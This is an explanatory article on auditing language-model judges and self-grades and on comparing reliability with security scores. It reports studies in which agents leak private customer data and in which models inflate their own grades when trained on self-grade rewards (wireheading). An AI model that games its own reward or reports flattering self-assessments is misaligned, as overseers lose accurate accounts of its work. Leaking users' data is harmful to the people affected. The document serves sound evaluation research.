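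Opus 4.7, the strictest judge, passed fewer insecure programs but also failed more secure ones, so using it would have lowered the models' security scores. Patir and colleagues simulated each judge's errors 2,000 times to see whether they could change the ranking. The same model came first in at least 98.7% of the simulations, so the ranking is more dependable than the scores.

The judge's accuracy also varied with the type of weakness. It did well on the 48 cases involving programs that should reject bad input, but noticeably worse on two kinds of injection flaw. Those had only five or six cases each, too few for a useful estimate. A developer who cares mainly about one type of weakness should ask for the judge's accuracy on that type and the number of cases used to measure it.

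*CESBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests what models know about protecting encryption on small devices, so it also measures knowledge rather than resistance. A Qwen model graded two kinds of written answer: explanations of why a security claim is true or false, and diagnoses of engineering problems. To check the grading, the researchers compared Qwen's marks with a second round of its own, with Grok-4.6's, and with one author's. That author saw neither Qwen's marks nor the names of the models. The table gives the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect.

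| Compared with | Reasons for a verdict | Engineering diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| The same judge again | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Grok-4.6 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| A person | 0.87 | 0.78 |

The judge's scores matched almost perfectly when it repeated the grading, but they matched another model's scores less closely and a person's least closely. These comparisons used different samples, so the exact gaps may not be meaningful, but an evaluator who had only repeated the grading would have been far too confident in the judge.

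The judge's bias also changed direction with the kind of answer. The judge scored reasons 2.3 points lower than the person did, a difference that could be due to chance, and diagnoses 3.6 points higher. A single correction for the whole benchmark would make the scores for one of the two parts less accurate. Zhou and colleagues found no sign that the bias depended on how well a model scored, so comparisons between the models are more reliable than any one model's score.

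### Checking what the agent did

If a breach leaves a trace, a program can check for it without a judge's opinion. *DUMA-Bench* works mainly in this way. Each task has a list of assertions, or statements that must be true when the task ends. One assertion, for example, is that no refund went to a customer who had not proved their identity. A program reconstructs the final state of the simulated system and fails the agent if the refund log contains a payment to such a customer, whatever the agent told them.

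Some breaches leave no trace in a database, such as when an agent correctly refuses a refund but reveals the customer's private details in its reply. So in nine of the 35 tasks, GPT-4o also reads the conversation and judges whether it meets a written expectation. The agent passes these tasks only if it passes both the program's check and GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was also one of the 14 tested models, so part of its security score is self-graded.

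Aleksandrov and colleagues checked 60 of GPT-4o's decisions by hand and agreed with 56. In most of the other four, the agent had behaved safely but had not mentioned a rule in the written expectation. GPT-4o was too strict in these cases, which would make the security scores slightly too low. These errors cannot affect the 26 tasks that a program scores without GPT-4o.

Assertions cover only anticipated breaches, so an agent that caused some other harm would pass. Several tasks also contain legitimate requests that the agent should carry out, but the benchmark counts any failed assertion as a successful attack, even when there was no attack.

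Even with a precise check, the score depends on the test conditions. The researchers ran every task twice, once with the agent working alone and once with a simulated user who could talk to it and, in some tasks, use tools. Attacks succeeded in 26.9% of the runs without a user and 41.1% of the runs with one. The attack success rate against GPT-5 rose from 25.7% to 64.7%, which moved it from fourth to twelfth place among the 14 models, while Qwen3.5-Plus did slightly better with a user.

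GPT-5 ran with its reasoning at the lowest setting, so its result may not apply to normal use. The change between conditions also combined several factors, including longer conversations and more opportunities to act, which the researchers did not test separately. But both conditions used the same scoring rules, so the judge is unlikely to explain a difference of this size. Security scores of 74 and 35 could both accurately describe GPT-5 in different settings.

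### Agents that look secure because they failed the task

A test that checks only for breaches may give an agent a good score because it cannot do its job. For example, an agent cannot leak data in an email that it never sends, and it will pass the refund assertion if it crashes before it reaches the refund system.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea in 2026. The institutes wanted to know whether agents would leak sensitive data in ordinary use, with no attacker involved. Three unnamed models carried out 12 office tasks, such as welcoming new employees and answering questions about deliveries. A fourth model read the log of each run, including the contents of any emails, and answered yes-or-no questions about whether the agent had done the task correctly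 and handled the data safely.

If the agent never took the step that a safety question referred to, the judge recorded "not applicable". The institutes left these answers out of the safety score but reported how many there were. The table uses the South Korean institute's results on the six tasks it designed and shows what the score would be under two other rules.

| Model | Correctness criteria met | Safety questions not applicable | Safety score if these count as safe | Safety score if left out (published) | Safety score if only demonstrated safety counts |
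|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90.2% | 4.6% | 84.6% | 83.8% | 80.0% |
| B | 84.5% | 8.6% | 92.0% | 91.2% | 83.4% |
| C | 74.2% | 19.1% | 84.0% | 80.2% | 64.9% |

Model C was the least able to do the tasks, and it failed to reach the risky step in almost a fifth of the safety questions. If these had counted as safe, it would have looked almost as safe as model A, but under the strictest rule it is 15 points behind. Nobody knows how it would have behaved at those steps, so its safety score on the full set of questions could be anywhere from 65% to 84%.

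Leaving out the untested questions is a reasonable compromise, since an agent that did nothing would get no safety score instead of a misleading perfect one. But an agent may still complete the easy steps and fail before the difficult ones, and its published score would then cover only the easier part of the test.

The two institutes also got different results from the same tasks, models and judge, because each had built its own testing software. On the South Korean tasks, model C met 89.7% of the correctness criteria in Singapore's version and left only 2.5% of the safety questions untested. Unfinished runs may explain part of this difference. Singapore excluded eight of model C's 60 runs because they had reached a step limit, while South Korea had no such runs. The excluded runs may well have contained many of the untested questions.

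An agent can also complete a task unsafely. In Singapore's version of a task about a delayed delivery, models A and C met every correctness criterion but fewer than half of the safety criteria. They answered the customer but also disclosed information they should have kept private. Model B met 97% of the correctness criteria and all of the safety criteria. Across both institutes and all 12 tasks, the share of runs that were both fully correct and fully safe ranged from 15% to 58%, depending on the model and task set.

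In tests with attackers, evaluators can likewise record how often the agent reached the document or message containing the attack, and publish that rate beside the security score. They can also run the tasks without attacks to measure how often the agent completes them. If it completes only 30%, a high security score may mostly mean that the attacks never had a chance to work.

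## Validating self-grades before they count as evidence of accuracy

The hypothetical model's score of 92 is the percentage of its own answers that it approved. Before treating that score as evidence of accuracy, an evaluator has to find out how often the approvals were right by having a grader other than the model check a sample of the answers. In the hypothetical audit below, checking 280 answers is enough to replace the 92% with an accuracy estimate of about 84%, plus or minus 4 points.

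### An audit of the invented model

The evaluator first freezes the 1,000 answers and their self-grades, and saves them with the model version, settings and grading prompt. Otherwise someone could rerun an answer or reword the prompt after seeing the errors, and the audit would then cover different grades from the published ones.

The evaluator then draws separate random samples from the answers the model passed and those it failed. The invented model passed 920 and failed 80, and the audit covers 200 of the passes and all 80 failures. A single random sample of 280 answers would include only about 22 failures, too few to show how many correct answers the model rejects.

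Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, recommend a similar starting procedure for any automatic grader. The evaluator groups the answers by automatic score, samples each group in proportion to its size, and weights the human grades by group size. In their tests on answers that people had already graded in full, the best further correction they tested for fixed groups cut the mean squared error by only 1% to 5%. Sampling some groups more heavily sometimes helped more, but it made the estimates worse when answers with confident scores were a mixture of good and bad. The answers a model passes when grading itself may well be such a mixture, so an evaluator shouldn't sample them less heavily than the rest.

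Proportional sampling would have narrowed the invented audit's interval slightly for these 1,000 questions, from 3.5 points either way to 3.1. Checking every failure is less precise but gives a better estimate of how well the model recognises its own errors.

Each sampled answer is then checked against a reference or, if none exists, graded by an expert. Experts should grade blind, with passes and failures shuffled together and the self-grades hidden. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether models recommend items missing from a catalogue, reports that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict and so pulled people towards it. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) found that its best automatic grader sometimes matched or beat a small group of nonexperts at reproducing experts' grades, so an audit by nonexperts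 might be no more accurate than the grades it checks.

The evaluator can now fill in the table of counts. Each checked pass counts as 4.6 passes (920 ÷ 200), and each failure counts as one.

| Self-grade | Answers | Checked | Right in audit | Wrong in audit | Estimated right | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 920 | 200 | 179 | 21 | 823 | 97 |
| Failed | 80 | 80 | 17 | 63 | 17 | 63 |
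| Total | 1,000 | 280 | 196 | 84 | 840 | 160 |

Of the checked passes, 89.5% were right, and so were 21.25% of the failures. Weighting each share by the size of its group gives the accuracy:

0.92 × 0.895 + 0.08 × 0.2125 ≈ 0.84

The 200 checked passes leave some uncertainty about the other 720. The standard error of the estimate is

0.92 × √[(0.895 × 0.105 / 200) × (1 − 200/920)] ≈ 0.018

and 1.96 times this gives a 95% interval of 3.5 points either way. The failures add nothing to it because the evaluator checked them all. If the 1,000 questions are themselves a random sample, for example of the questions that customers ask, chance in their selection widens the interval to about 4 points. The model's accuracy on such questions is then probably between 80% and 88%.

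The true uncertainty can be larger when questions share a source, since a model that misreads a document may get every question about it wrong. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in peer review. A model compared 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of 82 papers, and the researchers calculated their intervals by resampling whole papers instead of single pairs.

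The table also gives the model's sensitivity, 823/840 or about 0.98, and its specificity, 63/160 or about 0.39. The model approves nearly everything it gets right, but also about 61% of what it gets wrong. The specificity is fairly uncertain (roughly 0.32 to 0.50) because the checked passes included only 21 wrong answers.

Sensitivity and specificity have to be calculated from the estimated columns. The raw audit counts would skew them, giving 0.91 and 0.75 respectively, because the evaluator checked every failure but only about one in five passes.

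An overall figure can hide differences between topics and levels of difficulty, so the evaluator should repeat the calculation for each. Suppose the audit found that 97 of 100 passed answers were right in history and 82 of 100 in chemistry. A self-pass would be good evidence of a right answer in history but much weaker evidence in chemistry. The chemistry figure would have a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so anyone who wants to publish accuracy by topic needs a larger audit. It also helps to choose the topics in advance, because among 20 topics one or two will probably look bad by chance.

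The results apply only to the model, prompt and task that the evaluator audited. If only the grading prompt changes, the model can regrade the same answers and the expert grades remain usable. If the model or the task changes, the answers change too, and the experts have to grade a new sample.

### Correcting a pass rate with known error rates

An evaluator who knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity can use a formula to correct the grader's later pass rates. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

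Let θ be the true accuracy. The grader passes some right answers and some wrong ones, so the observed pass rate is

observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

observed rate = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity

and solving for θ gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

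For the invented model, the formula gives (0.92 + 0.395 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.395 − 1) = 0.315 / 0.375 = 0.84. This has to match the audit's result because the error rates came from the same 1,000 answers. The formula is useful when the model grades itself on new questions of the same kind. If the model passes 90% of 5,000 new answers, the corrected accuracy is about 79%.

A two-point drop in the pass rate has become a five-point drop in accuracy because of the division in the formula. Dividing by 0.375 multiplies any change in the pass rate, including changes due to chance, by about 2.7.

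Lee and colleagues also work out when a raw pass rate is too high. It overstates the accuracy if the accuracy is below

(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

which is about 0.97 for the invented model. A self-grader this lenient flatters itself unless it is right at least 97% of the time.

The correction becomes unreliable when sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1. The grader then passes right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, so its pass rate contains almost no information about accuracy. The correction's denominator is also close to zero, so small errors in the estimated rates produce large changes in the result.

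Poorly estimated rates can also produce impossible results. Correcting the invented model's 92% with the raw audit counts would give 101%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, three of the four corrected rates for one catalogue fell below zero because the specificity estimate came from only three labelled cases. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, the judge reported no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23, and the formula cannot recover defects from a count of zero.

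The error rates must also use the same unit as the score they correct. *Catching One in Five* measured its judge's sensitivity as the share of defect patterns caught, but used it to correct a rate calculated over individual conversational turns, so the paper presents its corrected figures as rough illustrations. For the same reason, sensitivity and specificity measured on single questions cannot correct a self-graded success rate on multi-step tasks.

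### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the grader's average error without estimating its sensitivity or specificity. It combines machine grades on a large set of answers with expert grades on a small random sample:

accuracy = pass rate on the large set − (pass rate in the sample − accuracy in the sample)

Suppose the invented model grades 10,000 of its answers and passes 91%. Experts then grade a random 200 of them. The model had passed 92% of that sample, but the experts found only 84% correct, so the self-grades are about 8 points too high. The estimated accuracy across all 10,000 answers is 91 − 8 = 83%.

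*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for pass-or-fail grades this method is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction when the samples are large. A refined version, PPI++, weights the machine grades by how informative they are. If they carry no information, the weight falls to zero and the estimate becomes the average of the expert grades, a fallback the Rogan-Gladen formula lacks.

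However, a lenient self-grader adds little information. With the invented model's error rates, adding even unlimited self-grades to 200 randomly sampled expert grades would make the estimate only about as precise as one from 270 expert grades alone. Better graders would save more work, but strong models are not always good graders. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people only 68% of the time on which of two chatbots had given the better reply.

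The answers that experts check also have to be a random sample. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most versions of the method assume that evaluators fix the sampling rule in advance. Evaluators who choose which answers to check next after seeing earlier results need one of the newer versions that allow for this.

### Why error rates cannot be borrowed

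Because expert grades are expensive, evaluators may want to measure a grader's error rates on one model's answers and reuse them for another's. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen formula still works if the second model gets a different proportion of answers right, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested what happens when they do not. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 in percentage points, and negative values mean Gemma 3 was behind.

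| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw verdicts | Corrected with shared error rates | PPI++ with labels for each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

Gemma 3 did better than Qwen 2.5 in biology, but both judges' raw verdicts put it well behind. Correcting the verdicts with shared error rates made the mistake two or three times as large. The 95% intervals excluded zero, so an evaluator would have confidently reported the wrong winner. The judges were much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Gemma 3 than for Qwen 2.5. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but made the intervals too wide to be useful; one ran from −64 to +53 points.

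In biology, the PPI++ estimate put the right model ahead, but the lead was about three times too large. In maths, the judges' overall ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not clearly differ between the two models, yet using the same error rates for both made a near-tie look like a clear defeat for Gemma 3. A test that finds no difference in error rates therefore does not by itself justify using the same rates for both models.

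Borrowing old error rates is even harder to justify for self-grades, because a new model brings both new answers and a new grader. If a new version of the invented model were still 84% accurate but passed 75% of its wrong answers instead of 61%, its self-graded score would rise from 92 to 94. Correcting that score with the old error rates would give an accuracy of 90%, six points too high.

### Repetition, stated confidence and agreement

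Several easier checks measure whether self-grades are consistent, but not whether they are accurate. The simplest is to have the model grade its answers again. A model that has learned a wrong date will approve it every time. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* notes that repeating a fixed prompt measures only the random variation in a model's output. Rewording the prompt tests only whether the verdicts depend on the wording.

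Internal-consistency statistics such as KR-20 can't replace checking a judge's verdicts against the correct ones. In the paper's simulations, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68, although the judge's error rate stayed the same. Comparing real verdicts with the correct ones showed which way a judge erred. Claude Haiku 4.5, which checked short science answers against a list of points, accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, so nearly all its errors were lenient.

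A model's stated confidence may match its accuracy on average and still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, measured how much this matters when a system acts automatically on confident answers and sends the rest to a person. They compared several ways to score confidence in 10,705 answers from Gemma 2 2B, a small model that was right 81% of the time. Ranking is the chance that a right answer scores above a wrong one, with ties counting as half. The last two columns give the share of answers the system could accept without review while keeping the accepted answers 90% or 95% accurate.

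| Source of the score | Ranking | Calibration error | Accepted at 90% | Accepted at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.88 | 0.22 | 85.5% | 62.1% |
| Probability the model gave to the words of its answer | 0.80 | 0.11 | 71.8% | 15.4% |
| Same model, asked separately to grade the answer | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0% | 0% |

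The two self-assessments had the lowest calibration errors in this table but were almost useless for automation. The stated confidence took only eight values, so no threshold could isolate a reliably accurate group. The trained classifier had the largest calibration error, but a simple rescaling reduced it to 0.006 without changing the ranking. This kind of rescaling cannot fix a poor ranking because it keeps the scores in the same order.

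The classifier needed tens of thousands of graded answers for training. On six new sets of questions, it could accept only 20.7% of the answers if 95% of those accepted had to be correct, even with a threshold chosen on those same answers. The experiment used one small model and mostly questions whose answers appear in a given passage, so larger models may assess themselves better. An evaluator can check whether they do only by comparing the models' confidence with graded answers.

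Agreement between models is weak evidence if they make the same mistakes. Suppose three graders each pass 60% of wrong answers. If their errors are independent, all three will pass about 22% of wrong answers. If they share misconceptions, the figure can be as high as 60%, in which case the second and third graders add nothing. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) makes the related criticism that methods combining verdicts from several prompts or repeated runs do not estimate how often the judge is wrong.

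The same problem can affect the reference grades. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. All the agents and judges came from one model family. The paper calls the model-made labels a real weakness, since high agreement with them could partly reflect shared errors.

A statistical model can help to show whether a disagreement is noise or a consistent pattern. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, set out a framework for this at the UK AI Security Institute. It treats each grade as a sum of effects, roughly

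grade = average + grader effect + effect of the model graded + interaction between the two

The grader effect measures leniency, and the interaction includes any self-preference, as does the residual in the matrix method described earlier. Further terms can show whether graders disagree consistently on certain questions or favour longer answers. Each estimate comes with a range of plausible values, which helps when there are few expert grades. The examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they illustrate the method but don't show how biased real graders are.

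In the invented audit, this framework could estimate how much more lenient the model is than the experts and whether the gap varies by topic. It requires the expert grades as a standard, and it could not separate self-preference from general leniency because the audit includes no other model's answers. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial*, a summary of the work, advises evaluators to test a grader on the specific task before relying on it.

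### Whether comparisons can do without labels

*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, May 2026) argues that evaluators can validate comparative safety scores without labelled answers. It presents SimpleAudit, a tool in which one model, the auditor, questions a target model and another model judges the conversation. The paper requires three kinds of evidence from such a tool.

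First, the scores should reflect a known difference between models. The researchers compared ordinary models with copies whose tendency to refuse harmful requests had been disabled. With the more capable local judges and auditors, a run of the ordinary model outscored a run of the altered copy at least 89% of the time. Second, the scores should depend mainly on the target. The choice of target explained more of the variation (0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1) than the choice of auditor (0.28) or judge (0.25). Third, the scores should stabilize over repeated runs. For the ordinary models, the typical distance from the ten-run average fell from 8.3 points after one run to 0.9 after nine.

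The invented model's self-grades could pass the first and third tests and still be badly inflated. Suppose a damaged copy is right only 50% of the time but makes grading errors at the same rates as the original. It would give itself 79, compared with 92 for the original. Repeated runs would give steady scores and easily separate the two, although the copy's score is 29 points too high and the original's is 8 points too high. The second test does not work for self-grades, because changing the target also changes the judge.

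Gautam and colleagues expect much of a judge's error to cancel when evaluators compare two models, since a judge that is too strict will grade both too strictly. This argument is stronger when one external judge grades every model, but Fiedler's biology results show that it can still fail. Each judge there graded both models' answers, but graded one model's less accurately and ranked the wrong model first. The analysis in *When No Benchmark Exists* adds up separate effects for the target, auditor and judge, and has no term for judge errors that depend on the target.

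The known difference in the first test is also a kind of label, but it applies to a whole model instead of a single answer. The test shows that the tool can detect disabled refusals, which may be a much larger difference than the one between two products a buyer is considering. The validation used only eight scenarios, and all the local models came from the Qwen3.5 family. Even in this narrow setup, judge quality varied widely, and the smallest judge gave a low severity or a pass to 44% of the conversations that a GPT-5 judge rated as critical or high-severity failures.

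These tests can therefore expose a bad scoring tool and show that a better one responds to differences between models. They cannot establish how often a model is right, or which of two similar models is safer. Gautam and colleagues say that the tests do not prove that a score reflects real-world safety, so their claim is narrower than the paper's title might suggest. They propose comparing the scores with human judgement next.

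### Self-grades as training rewards

A self-grade that has passed an audit needs to be audited again if developers start using it as a training reward. Training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. If the reward is the model's own grade, the model can increase it by doing better work or, usually more easily, by giving the same work a higher grade.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, under three conditions. In the first, an external score was the reward and the models did not grade themselves. In the second, they graded themselves, but the reward was still the external score. In the third, the self-grade was the reward. The tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds.

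The researchers measured grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average external score, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the self-grade was the reward and 0.55 when the self-grade was not used in training. Llama's rewards rose to about 0.95 while the external score of its summaries was about 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the version trained on external scores. Inflation was much lower for the film reviews, at about 0.20, perhaps because it is easier to tell whether a review is positive than whether a summary is good.

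Comparing 0.92 with 0.55 is more informative than either number alone. The external score for summaries measured how many words they shared with a reference summary, and even a good summary can score well below 1, so some of the apparent inflation comes from comparing two different scales. But the second and third conditions used the same self-grading prompt and external score, so the difference between them is good evidence that the reward caused additional inflation.

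A model can also inflate its grades while learning the task. Mistral reached 75% accuracy in arithmetic but still graded itself too highly, so higher accuracy does not show that self-grades remain valid. Africa and Ting tested only small models, and larger ones may behave differently. The safest course is to audit new answers after training, using experts or reference checks that played no part in the reward. An external judge's verdicts need the same audit if developers have used them as the reward, since the model may have learned to produce answers that the judge favors.

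### Ranking answers, flagging doubtful ones and reporting accuracy

How much evidence a self-grade needs depends on the claim it is used to support. The last column gives the results of the invented audit.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-grades rank right answers above wrong ones | Self-grades compared with expert or reference grades for a sample of both right and wrong answers | A right answer beats a wrong one 39% of the time, ties 60% and loses 1% |
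| Self-failed answers deserve review | Error rates among both the failed and the passed answers | 79% of failed answers are wrong, and about 10% of passed ones |
| The model has a certain accuracy | A weighted audit of representative answers, with an interval | 84%, probably between 80% and 88% |

Ranking requires the least accuracy, because the grades can all be too high and still be in the right order. But the invented model grades answers only as pass or fail, so its grades are mostly ties and would be a poor way to choose the best of several answers.

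The self-grades are more useful for flagging errors. A person who reviewed the 80 failed answers would find 63 errors, about 39% of the total, while reading only 8% of the answers. The remaining errors, roughly 97, are among the passed answers, which are 89.5% accurate. If the company needs 95% accuracy without further review, it cannot get there with these self-grades, because a pass/fail grade has no threshold to raise.

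To report accuracy, the publisher should print the 84% with its interval and state that it comes from an audit of 280 answers. If the publisher also prints the 92, it should label that figure as the share of answers the model approved.

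## Deciding which comparisons between reliability and security hold

The audit lowered the invented model's reliability score from 92 to about 84, but that alone does not show whether the model is more reliable than secure. The gap between the two published scores is a sum:

observed gap = difference in the properties + difference in grader error + difference in items and scale

The gap between a system's reliability score and its security score has three parts. The first is the difference between its actual reliability and security, which is what a reader wants to know. The second is the difference in grader error, which is the number of points the self-grader wrongly adds to the reliability score minus the number the judge wrongly adds to the security score. The third comes from how hard the questions and attacks are, how many attempts each attack gets, and how the tests convert results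 into points.

For the invented model, the three terms add up to 31. Anyone who concludes that the model is 31 points more reliable than secure assumes that the sum is 31 + 0 + 0. It could also be 0 + 17 + 14, which would make the model equally reliable and secure, or −10 + 17 + 24, which would make it more secure than reliable. Testing more questions and attacks would make the total more precise but would not separate the three terms. Adding more models would not separate them either if each model graded its own answers and one judge graded all the attacks, because reliability and security would still have different graders.

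### The multitrait-multimethod design

Psychologists ran into this problem with personality tests. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) called every test a "trait-method unit", because its scores reflect both a trait and the method of measuring it. Suppose a theory predicts that trait A correlates with trait B but not with trait C. If a researcher finds this pattern after measuring A and B by questionnaire and C by observing behaviour, it may have appeared only because A and B share a method.

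One way to check whether such comparisons hold is to measure at least two traits, such as reliability and security, by at least two methods each, and correlate all the results. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly with each other than with measures of other traits, ideally even those made by the same method.

One of their examples shows how much the method can matter. Peer ratings and objective tests were both used to measure the intelligence and effort of 166 people. The correlation between intelligence and effort was 0.66 in the peer ratings but 0.10 in the objective tests, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. A researcher with only the ratings would have concluded that intelligent people work harder. The peers' ratings of intelligence also had the same correlation, 0.46, with the objective measure of effort as with the objective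 measure of intelligence.

Self-ratings also had problems. In earlier research on leadership, Campbell compared officers' self-ratings with ratings by their subordinates. The two ratings of the same behaviour agreed better than ratings of different behaviours for only one of 11 kinds of behaviour. In another study, trainee psychologists tended to rate themselves favourably. But in one set of personality data, self-ratings separated the traits better than a much longer questionnaire did.

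The smallest version of this design needs four measures, and the invented model's table contains two of them, self-graded reliability and externally judged security. These differ in both trait and method, so the table doesn't show how much each of those differences contributes to the gap.

The original design is of limited use here because it relies on correlations across many subjects, and a correlation does not change if every model adds eight points to its own score. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, note that later researchers added a check on whether different methods give the same average level, which is closer to what is needed to compare scores in a table. Their update of the design also corrects for measurement error, but they demonstrate it on 18,047 students, far more subjects than there are AI models to test.

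They also stress that whether something counts as trait or method depends on the purpose of the study. A model's leniency towards its own answers is a source of error in a study of its accuracy, but it is what a study of whether the model recognises its mistakes is meant to measure.

### How grader error can reverse the gap

Suppose someone has checked the security judge against human verdicts. It recognises 85% of the attacks that the model resisted (a sensitivity of 0.85) and 95% of those that worked (a specificity of 0.95). The correction formula from the previous section then gives

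(0.61 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.56 / 0.80 = 0.70

The judge understated the model's security by 9 points, and the self-grades overstated its reliability by 8. These errors account for 17 points of the 31-point gap. Subtracting the corrected security score from the corrected reliability score gives a gap of 84 − 70 = 14 points.

The direction of the judge's errors matters as much as their size. If the two rates were swapped, with sensitivity at 0.95 and specificity at 0.85, the corrected security score would be 57.5 and the gap would be 26.5.

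Even the sign depends on the self-grader. The audit found that the model catches about 39% of its wrong answers. Had it caught only 20%, with the same sensitivity of 0.98, its 92 would have meant

(0.92 + 0.20 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.20 − 1) = 0.12 / 0.18 ≈ 0.67

Security would then lead by 3 points, but the published table would be the same. The two would be equal if the self-grader caught 22% of its wrong answers. The audit's range for that figure was 32% to 50%, which makes a reversal unlikely for this model. Without an audit, a reader would have no reason to assume a catch rate of 39% rather than 20%.

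### Grading both dimensions with both graders

Crossed grading applies Campbell and Fiske's layout to the scores of a single model. The invented model grades its answers and also reads the record of each attack and judges whether it resisted. The external judge grades the same answers and the same attacks. Both graders use the same rubrics and see the same evidence. Suppose the results are these:

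| | Self-graded | Externally judged | Effect of self-grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 92 | 83 | +9 |
| Security | 78 | 61 | +17 |
| Gap | 14 | 22 | |

The published gap of 31 is between self-graded reliability (92) and externally judged security (61), so the two scores differ in both dimension and grader. When the model grades both dimensions, the gap is 14, which matches the corrected gap above only by coincidence. When the external judge grades both, the gap is 22. If the publisher had swapped the graders, reliability would have been 83 and security 78, a gap of 5.

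Reliability scores average 18 points higher than security scores, and self-graded scores average 13 points higher than externally judged ones. The published table compares self-graded reliability with externally judged security, so its 31-point gap is the sum of these differences. Swapping the graders would have reduced the gap to 5 points. But evaluators cannot apply a 13-point correction everywhere, because self-grading adds 9 points to reliability and 17 to security. Only a crossed design, in which both graders score both dimensions, could have revealed that this model grades its security more generously than its reliability.

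The externally judged gap of 22 is the best of the three because the same judge scores both dimensions. It still doesn't measure how much the model's reliability exceeds its security, because one judge can make different errors on different material. With the same error rates on answers as on attacks, this judge would have given a model with 84% accuracy a score of about 72. It gave 83, so it must grade answers more accurately than attacks.

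The two scores also still come from different test items. If the 61 came from 500 attacks and the testers added 500 easy ones that the model always resists, its security score would rise to 80.5 and the gap would fall from 22 points to 2.5, with the same model and the same judge. Crossed grading removes much of the grader's effect but does not change the last term of the sum, the effect of using different items.

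### Whether the two scales can be linked

Equating is the strictest of the established methods in educational testing for relating scores from different tests. It adjusts for differences in difficulty between forms of one test, so that examinees can expect the same score whichever form they take (Kolen, 2025, *Module 6 Linking and Equating I CTT Methods*). It is meant for small differences between forms that test developers have tried to make alike. *Module 10 Linking and Equating II IRT Methods* (2025) warns that no equating procedure works adequately for tests that differ markedly in content, difficulty or reliability (which in psychometrics means repeatability).

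Reliability and security tests are designed to measure different things. Scores from two tests can be equated only if both tests measure the same thing, but if these two did, it would make no sense to say that a model is more reliable than secure. The test conditions also differ, because security tests involve attackers who adapt, while reliability tests use a fixed list of questions.

Weaker forms of linking are possible, but they don't produce interchangeable scores. The National Research Council's *Uncommon Measures* (1999) contrasts links between different educational tests, which are inexact, with temperature conversion, where 35 degrees Celsius is always 95 degrees Fahrenheit.

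A simple link matches scores that are equally far from the average of some group. An evaluator tests a panel of models on both dimensions and calculates

matching security score = average security + (reliability score − average reliability) × (spread of security ÷ spread of reliability)

where spread is the standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from their average. The result depends on the panel. Below, the invented model has its corrected scores of 84 and 70, and both panels are invented too.

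| Panel | Reliability: average, spread | Security: average, spread | Security score that matches 84 | Apparent result for the model's 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models | 72, 6 | 64, 12 | 88 | More reliable than secure |
| Leading models | 87, 3 | 70, 10 | 60 | More secure than reliable |

*Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) treats this kind of instability as a warning sign. An equating function should be the same for every population, while links between tests that cannot be equated may change from one group to another. The link in the table can still show whether the model stands out more for reliability or for security among a named set of models.

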